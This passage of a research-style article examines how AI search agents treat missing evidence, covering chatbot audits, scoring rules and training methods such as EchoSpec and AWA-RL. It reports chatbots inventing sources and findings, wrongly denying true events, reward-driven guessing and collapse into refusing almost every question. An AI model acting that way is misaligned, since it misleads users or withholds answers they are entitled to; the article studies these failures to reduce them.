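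NPR, the American public radio network, carried out a more systematic audit with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* describes how they put 30 questions to six chatbots in July 2026 about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread. For each story, one question was neutral and the other assumed that the story was true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

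One reply shows why the order of information in an answer matters. Meta AI was asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. NPR rightly did not count the reply as a debunking.

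The NPR audit's main weakness is that it used only false stories. A chatbot that denied everything would have scored 100%, so the audit would reward the habit that led ChatGPT to deny Maduro's capture. Full Fact also concentrated on false claims, but it recorded a few wrong denials. For example, after correcting one error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, Grok claimed that he was not the mayor.

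### Building a better test

A better test would include true and false claims about the same kinds of event, and would group them by the chance that such an event would be reported. The true claims should come from lists that don't depend on the press, like those used to estimate that chance. To make false claims, the testers can move real events to another town or week and check the list to make sure nothing similar happened there at that time. They can write the true and false claims in the same style. They can then see whether an agent treats finding no reports of a coup differently from finding no reports of a killing in a cut-off village.

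The search tool should return only pages that were available at a chosen time, since later reports would reveal the answer. The pages should be archived copies, because publishers often edit articles after publication. Testers can ask each question as of one hour, one day and one week after the supposed event to check whether the agent gives more weight to a lack of reports as time passes.

The events should also be too recent or obscure for the agent to remember. *LiveBrowseComp* shows that this is possible. Besides the experiment with missing documents, it contains 335 new questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory. With search, the models scored 28% to 43%, 14 to 36 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp. The two sets were about equally hard for people, who solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of BrowseComp's.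 Such questions need to be replaced regularly, because newer models will learn the facts.

Deleting reports is useful but can distort the scores. Suppose a test contains 50 true and 50 false claims, and a normal search would confirm 45 of the true ones. Five of the 55 unconfirmed claims would then be true, so an agent should give each about a 9% chance of being true. If the testers delete all the reports, none of the 100 claims has any confirmation and half of them are true. An agent that still says 9% will score badly, although its reasoning would be right in normal use. Testers should therefore score these cases separately. They can also tell the agent that the town's newspaper is missing from the index, and check whether it then treats the lack of confirmation as weaker evidence against the claim.

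The agent should state a probability for each claim, and the score should reward honest ones. The Brier loss does this. It is the average of (q − x)², where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower loss is better. An agent that believes a claim has probability p but states q should expect a loss of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

This is smallest when q equals p, so the agent can't gain by exaggerating or by hedging.

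Suppose 40% of the uncorroborated claims in a set are true. Half come from places with little news coverage, where 70% are true, and half come from well-covered places, where 10% are true.

| What the agent says | Brier loss |
|---|---|
| 0% for every claim | 0.40 |
| 40% for every claim | 0.24 |
| 70% where coverage is poor and 10% where it is good | 0.15 |

Counting right and wrong verdicts would hide the difference between the first two agents. Both consider every claim more likely false than true, so both would be right 60% of the time.

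The Brier loss penalizes a near-certain wrong denial hardly more than a less confident one, which is a drawback when a wrong denial would do serious harm. If a claim turns out to be true, an agent that said 5% loses 0.90 and one that said 0.1% loses 0.998. A logarithmic score takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened, so the same two answers lose about 3.0 and 6.9, and an answer of 0% has an infinite loss. Testers who use this score usually need to set a minimum probability, or a single wrong answer of 0% will outweigh all the others.

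Testers should also run each question several times. When Pavlíček and colleagues sent their model the same 293 requests again, it changed its verdict on 20 of them. Finally, testers should record which pages reached the model, so they can tell whether an agent searched badly or misjudged what it found.

### Censored places

None of these tests measures how agents reason about places where news is suppressed. The NPR audit covered stories spread by authoritarian governments, but only false ones, and only in English. Language may matter a great deal. NPR describes a study in *Nature* that found models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese. The study found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom.

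Testers could build questions from past internet shutdowns. For example, they could limit the search to pages available on 9 January 2026, the day after Iran cut its connection, and ask whether security forces had killed thousands of protesters. To measure calibration, they would need questions about many shutdowns, including those during which nobody was killed.

The right answers for such a test are hard to establish. If a government hid a killing so well that no evidence ever emerged, the testers would label a true claim as false. An agent that treated missing evidence as proof that a claim was false would then score best in the places where censorship had worked. The testers can reduce this problem by using only shutdowns that independent investigators later examined on the ground and leaving out any claim the investigators could not settle.

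## Training agents and designing their search tools

Developers can change how an agent handles missing evidence by changing its training rewards or what its search tool returns when a search fails.

### Why rewarding exact answers teaches guessing

Many search agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts questions many times and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is exact match, which gives 1 point if the agent's answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. An agent with a 2% chance of guessing right therefore expects 0.02 points from guessing and 0 from abstaining, so it does best by always guessing.

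Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the same argument about the tests developers use to compare models. They imagine two models with the same knowledge, one that says when it is unsure and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on any test that counts only right answers. They argue that because most of the main tests score this way, adding a few honesty tests will not help much.

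A later article by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compares OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was slightly higher for o4-mini, but it answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

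Yang and colleagues used exact-match training to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions by searching 21 million Wikipedia passages. The prompt allowed it to abstain. Before training, it abstained on 47% of test questions whose supporting evidence the researchers had deleted. Within 100 training steps, that share fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs.

Some of the caution lost in training was of little use. Deleting the evidence raised abstention in this study by only 5 to 10 percentage points, so the untrained model must also have abstained on about 40% of the questions whose evidence was intact. The model had never been good at detecting missing evidence, so training mostly removed a general habit of abstaining.

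Exact-match training also gives an agent no reason to check an answer it has already found. Search-R1, an open agent trained this way, averaged about 2.5 searches per question on the normal collection. When the researchers added eight pages that repeated one answer, it averaged 1.9, whether that answer was true or false. Stopping early caused most of the resulting errors. After eight false pages were added, three agents switched from a correct answer to the false one 25% to 34% of the time if they had retrieved the original evidence, and 70% to 85% of the time if they had not.

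### How EchoSpec changes the training

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published EchoSpec, a training method designed to correct both faults. It starts with 3,968 questions that an agent can answer only by combining several Wikipedia articles. For each question, the researchers know which passage states the answer, and they alter the collection in five ways.

| Change to the collection | Right response |
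|---|---|
| Add paraphrases of the passage that states the answer | The original answer |
| Add pages that repeat a false answer | The original answer |
| Add pages that repeat the true answer | The original answer |
| Edit the passage so that it states a different answer | The new answer |
| Remove the passages that support the answer | Abstain |

The added pages have the same wording whether their answer is true or false. An agent therefore can't learn to spot false pages by their style or to trust an answer because many pages repeat it, and has to find the original passage instead.

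Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already sometimes produces, and untrained agents rarely search past the first results. The first stage of training, called the warm-start, therefore uses worked examples from a larger model. The researchers gave that model a hint naming the articles that led to the answer. They kept an example only if the model found the original passage and answered correctly, or if it abstained after at least three searches when the evidence was missing. The larger model could search for an article only if the question named it or its title appeared in something the model had already read. The researchers then removed the hints and trained the small model to imitate the examples.

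One test question asks when the person who employed William Flannery as an architect entered the publishing business. Eight false pages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, read three of them and answered 1890. The EchoSpec agent found that Flannery had worked for William Randolph Hearst, searched for Hearst, and found the article with the right year, 1887.

The second stage is reinforcement learning with a new set of rewards:

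- The agent gets 1 point for a right answer if it has retrieved the original passage, or for abstaining when the evidence is missing.
- It gets 0.25 points for a right answer if it has not retrieved that passage.
- It gets 0 points for abstaining when the collection contains the answer.
- It loses λ points for anything else, which usually means a wrong answer.

The researchers set λ to 0.1. They also gave a bonus for retrieving the relevant passages, whatever the agent then answered.

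### When answering pays

Suppose the agent has retrieved the original passage and its answer has a probability p of being right. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses λ if it is wrong, so it expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p(1 + λ) − λ

Abstaining on such a question earns 0, so answering pays only if this is positive, which means that

p > λ / (1 + λ)

If λ is 1, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. If λ is 3, the threshold is 75%. Exact match sets λ to 0, so the agent should answer if it has any chance of being right.

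EchoSpec's penalty of 0.1 gives a very lenient threshold of 9%. If the agent hasn't retrieved the original passage, a right answer earns 0.25 points instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 0.1 / 0.35, or about 29%.

These thresholds apply only if the collection contains the answer. An agent that has searched without success has to consider that it may not, in which case abstaining earns 1 point. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the evidence is missing, abstaining is worth 0.2 points on average. Even an answer that is certain to be right if the evidence exists is worth only 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18 points. In EchoSpec, the reward for abstaining correctly can therefore encourage more caution than the small penalty does.

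### Telling the model what a mistake costs

No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing an elevator's capacity limit. They propose open rubrics, which are test questions that state the penalty for a wrong answer. As before, a penalty of 9 means a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

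They tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions stated no penalty and only right answers counted, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every score, with GPT-5 rising from 0.18 to 0.30. The penalty therefore gives developers who want a high score a reason to adopt the safeguard.

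Without the safeguard, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9. They would have scored higher by never answering, so they were badly overconfident even after reading the penalty for a mistake.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question. Their scoring also has categories only for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, not for an answer such as "probably false".

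### How normalisation cancels the penalty

EchoSpec uses a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. The model attempts the same question several times, and training makes attempts like those that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Standard GRPO also divides each attempt's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread.

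Suppose a model attempts a question six times and never gets it right. It abstains twice, scoring 0 each time, and answers wrongly four times, scoring −λ each time. The average score is −2λ/3, so each abstention is 2λ/3 above average and each wrong answer is λ/3 below. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.47λ, gives about +1.41 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong answer, whatever λ is.

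In a group like this, a penalty of 0.1 has the same effect as a penalty of 3. If one attempt had been right, λ would have cancelled only partly. When Yang and colleagues used standard normalisation with λ at 0.1, the model was abstaining on 61% to 79% of answerable questions within 50 steps. Normalisation had turned a small penalty into a strong incentive to abstain on any question the model usually failed. EchoSpec therefore subtracts the average but does not divide by the standard deviation.

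### What EchoSpec achieved

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows are averages over seven standard sets of questions, with no altered pages.

| | Untrained | Exact match | EchoSpec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches from a right answer to one that eight false pages repeat | 59% | 68% | 29% |
| Answers correctly despite eight false pages | 6% | 8% | 17% |
| Abstains when the evidence is missing | 49% | 1% | 38% |
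| Is right when it answers | 41% | 37% | 47% |
| Is right, out of all questions | 29% | 37% | 35% |

EchoSpec halved the rate at which the model accepted repeated falsehoods, but the model still answered only about one in six questions involving these falsehoods correctly. Its answers to ordinary questions became more reliable, but it answered slightly fewer of them correctly than it did with exact-match training.

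The training did much less to teach the model to recognize when evidence was missing. The trained model abstained on 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% of those with intact evidence, a difference of only about ten points. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better, abstaining on 52.5% and 25.0% respectively, but that result comes from a single training run.

Without the warm-start, the model switched to the repeated false answer 69% of the time. With the penalty removed (λ = 0), the switching rate stayed at 29%, but abstention when evidence was missing fell to 21%. Better searching evidently protected the agent from repeated falsehoods, while the penalty mainly preserved abstention.

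The agent's caution also depended partly on familiar wording. A single language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the false pages in the training data. The agent switched to the false answer 19% of the time when Qwen3-32B had also written the test pages, and 39% of the time when Phi-4 had written them. Among questions where the agent missed the original evidence, it abstained on 31% with Qwen3-32B's pages and 15% with Phi-4's.

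Yang and colleagues have not tested EchoSpec on the live web, where rankings change and publishers try to manipulate them. The method also needs questions whose supporting evidence is already known, and these are much harder to collect for recent news than for Wikipedia.

### Rewards that depend on the model's ability

An alternative is to give points for abstaining instead of deducting them for errors. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that a fixed reward could lead a model to abstain on nearly every question. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. When the model had no earlier training in search, it ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions.

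Zhang and colleagues also used GRPO, so normalisation probably contributed to this collapse. If no attempt in a group is right, dividing by the standard deviation makes a reward of 0.05 for abstaining have as much effect as a reward of 0.5. Abstaining is also easier than searching, so an agent that often fails at first can learn to abstain before it learns to search well.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, abstention-aware reinforcement learning (AWA-RL), adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question. They first measure p, how often the model gets the question right when it can't abstain. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a setting they call the "courage" factor. With their preferred value of 0.2, abstaining earns about 0.45 points on a question the model gets right 5% of the time and 0.13 points on one it gets right half the time. Abstaining therefore earns more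 than answering, on average, when the model's success rate is below about 25%. The method also lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains less.

AWA-RL raised the share of correct answers among those the model gave from 55.9% to 66.2%, for a model already trained on examples of searching. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

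When Yang and colleagues tested the released AWA-RL agent on questions with deleted evidence, however, it never explicitly abstained. On one of their two test sets, it used all four of its allowed searches and then tried to run a fifth in about 60% of cases. Allowing eight searches raised abstention only to about 0.5%. These results are so far from the original ones that a difference in set-up may explain part of the gap, but they also suggest that learned abstention may not carry over to new conditions.

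The AWA-RL reward also depends on how well the model does, which is different from whether evidence exists. A model that does badly on questions about a region could learn to abstain on all of them, even when the region has a complete official record. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method may produce more refusals on topics related to minority cultures and less widely used languages.

Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *KbSD*, take both the model's knowledge and its search results into account. They sort training questions into four groups:

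| | Search results are good | Search results are poor |
|---|---|---|
| Model usually knows the answer | Combine both | Rely on memory |
| Model usually doesn't know | Rely on the search | Abstain |

During training, one copy of the model receives a hint that includes the right group, and a second copy learns to reproduce its reasoning word by word without the hint. This gives the second copy far more guidance than a single score at the end of each attempt. Feng and colleagues also penalise refusals in the three groups where the model should answer, to discourage it from refusing every question.

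The measure of success is an "unreliability rate", which is 100% minus the model's score for correct answers and minus the share of questions it refuses. On Qwen2.5-7B, the average rate fell to 41%, compared with 58% for an earlier method that used the same four groups but rewarded only the outcome. But a model that refused every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. The main results combine correct answers and refusals, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from answering better.

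The rule for the top right group also follows one side's position in the dispute described earlier about remembered answers, because it has the model rely on memory no matter how thorough the search was.

### A search tool that can refuse

Developers who build on commercial models usually can't train them because they don't have access to the weights, but they can change the search tool. In the main part of their study, published in October 2026, Chandradevan and colleagues used the Wikipedia index from which they had removed the answers to 557 questions, and had the search tool return a message that it had found nothing.

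They compared five wordings and did not tell the agents in advance that the tool could refuse. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which the agents abstained. The average covers Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

| What the tool returned | Average of three models | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| The usual irrelevant passages | 24.4% | 28.2% |
| A warning that the passages might be irrelevant, then the passages | 29.2% | 29.4% |
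| An empty list | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| A short code for "no result" | 79.5% | 49.7% |
| The code and an explanation that the index might lack the information | 83.7% | 57.3% |
| The same, with advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% | 80.7% |

The share of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5% with the explanation. The warning had little effect because the agents could still read the irrelevant passages. When a search has probably missed, the tool should therefore withhold the passages, at least from agents like these. The advice also mattered a great deal for Haiku.

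Stronger models mostly ignored the refusal. With the explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on 3.2% of the unanswerable questions, up from 1.4% with the usual passages. They answered from memory instead, and were right about 39% of the time and wrong about 43%. They abstained more often, 17.3% of the time, when the tool was unchanged but their system prompt told them to answer "unknown" if the search results contained no supporting evidence.

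If an agent checks recent news, which it can't verify from memory, its developer should therefore also put the instruction in the system prompt and test whether the agent follows it.

Search-R1 abstained less than 1% of the time, probably because its exact-match training had never rewarded abstaining. When it gave a wrong answer after the search tool had refused its requests, its reasoning usually included findings it had never seen. In one case, the tool refused four times in a row, and the agent wrote that it had found out who Laertes's father was.

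### Detecting a failed search

In those experiments, the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index, so the tool refused every time it should have and never by mistake. A real tool has to detect a failed search from its own results. Chandradevan and colleagues tested several miss detectors with Qwen3-8B. In each table cell, the first figure is for questions people typed into Google, and the second is for questions that require two Wikipedia articles.

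| Detector | Unanswerable questions it caught | Answerable questions it wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| A formula based on the search engine's scores | 16% / 37% | 5% / 7% |
| A reranking model with a strict limit on false refusals | 26% / 39% | 4% / 6% |
| The same model with a looser limit | 46% / 61% | 8% / 11% |
| A language model that judges each passage | 61% / 71% | 28% / 34% |

The agent's abstention rate rose roughly in line with the share of misses a detector caught, so better detectors would directly help agents that obey refusals. Current detectors either fail to catch most misses or interfere with many successful searches. When the language model acted as judge for Claude Haiku 4.5, Haiku's accuracy on answerable two-article questions fell from 54% to 45%.

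False refusals are a bigger problem when few questions are unanswerable. Suppose a detector makes an agent refuse half of the unanswerable questions and 10% of the answerable ones. If 100 of 1,000 questions are unanswerable, the agent will refuse 50 of those and 90 of the other 900, so almost two-thirds of its refusals will be mistakes.

Even a perfect detector could establish that the index contains no report of the factory fire, but not whether the index would have contained one if the fire had happened, so an agent still would not know what to conclude. The agent might also mistake "no reliable results" for evidence that the claim is false.

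The tool could instead describe its coverage, for example:

> No report matched the search. For the past week, this index contains 31 local stories from the town's newspaper, the latest from Monday. It contains nothing from the fire service.

The operator of an index can produce much of this description from its own records, without guessing whether each query has failed. The description would also supply the information that models in the CROWN-QA tests had the most trouble inferring. But the operator may not know how many stories the newspaper published that week, so the agent would still have to check a sample on the newspaper's website.

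### Rewarding "probably false" and "unknown"

None of the training methods above teaches an agent to conclude that a claim is false because a search found no evidence for it. They count abstaining as correct when neither the search nor the model's memory supplies an answer. This makes sense for their questions, such as what year Hearst entered publishing, because a lack of evidence can't supply a date. But a lack of reports can make it unlikely that a fire happened. An agent with only this training might read every story in the town's newspaper, find no mention of a fire, and still answer "unknown".

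The missing kind of training would reward "probably false" when coverage is complete or nearly complete, and "unknown" when it is thin. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a correct verdict of "probably false" or "probably true", loses 3 points for a wrong one, and gets 0 for "unknown". It then scores best on average by giving a verdict only when it is at least 75% confident in it.

Suppose also that 40% of the claims are true, and that a search confirms 90% of the true ones in well-covered towns but only 10% in towns with little coverage. About 94% of the unconfirmed claims from well-covered towns are then false, so answering "probably false" earns 0.75 points on average. In towns with little coverage, only 62.5% of the unconfirmed claims are false, so the same answer loses 0.5 points on average and "unknown" is better.

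One set of rewards can therefore teach both responses without anyone labeling each town's coverage, because the reward depends on whether the claim is true. In EchoSpec, by contrast, the reward for abstaining depends on whether the researchers deleted the evidence.

Another option is to reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training a model to give an answer and a numerical confidence, with a reward that combines correctness and a Brier score. The method substantially improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. A search agent trained in a similar way could say that a fire is 6% likely in one town and 37% likely in another, and an editor and a casual reader could each apply their own threshold.

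Claims for the training set could come from lists that don't depend on the press, as in the test proposed earlier. Each claim would appear with at least two versions of the searchable collection, one with the town's newspaper and one without. The agent would need to be able to tell the versions apart, either by reading the tool's description of its coverage or by searching for other local events. The set should also include official registers, some complete and some partial, so that the agent learns when it can answer "no" outright.

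The trainers should remove the whole newspaper, not only the story about the fire. If they deleted half of the reports that confirm true claims in well-covered towns and changed nothing else, the share of unconfirmed claims that are false would fall from 94% to 73%, just below the threshold. The agent would then learn to say "unknown" even after reading a thorough newspaper.

A warm start like EchoSpec's could supply worked examples in which an agent checks what a source covers before it draws a conclusion from not finding a claim there.

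### Risks of this training

The most obvious danger is that the agent will learn to answer "unknown" to every claim. Trainers should avoid the normalisation that cancels small penalties, and they should track how often the agent says "unknown" when it has a complete source. They could also score the two versions of each claim as a pair, as in CROWN-QA.

An agent may also learn to give up early where coverage is poor. In the example above, a search in a town with little coverage confirms only 4% of claims, so searching earns an average of only 0.04 points more than saying "unknown" immediately. If the agent loses points for each search, it may stop searching in such places, even when a query in the local language would have found a report. Trainers could counter this by including enough claims that only a second or third search can confirm.

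Too many false claims in training could instead teach the agent to deny anything it couldn't confirm, much as ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. If 80% of the claims were false, an agent that answered "probably false" without searching would earn an average of 0.2 points. The trainers should therefore vary the share of true claims and give the agent some information about that share, such as whether the claims come from eyewitnesses or from anonymous posts.

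The agent could also learn to answer from the country alone if every training example from Sudan had thin coverage and every example from Germany had good coverage. It would then answer "unknown" to a claim about Sudan even when it had a complete register, and "probably false" to a claim about a German village with no newspaper. The training set should therefore include complete sources from poorly covered countries and incomplete ones from well-covered countries.

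An agent rewarded for checking coverage may run the checks without using the results. It might search for another local event, fail to find it, and still conclude that the fire didn't happen. To catch this, the trainers could change only the result of that check and see whether the agent's answer changes. They should run such tests on towns, countries and writing styles that were absent from the training set, because much of EchoSpec's caution disappeared when a different model wrote the false pages.
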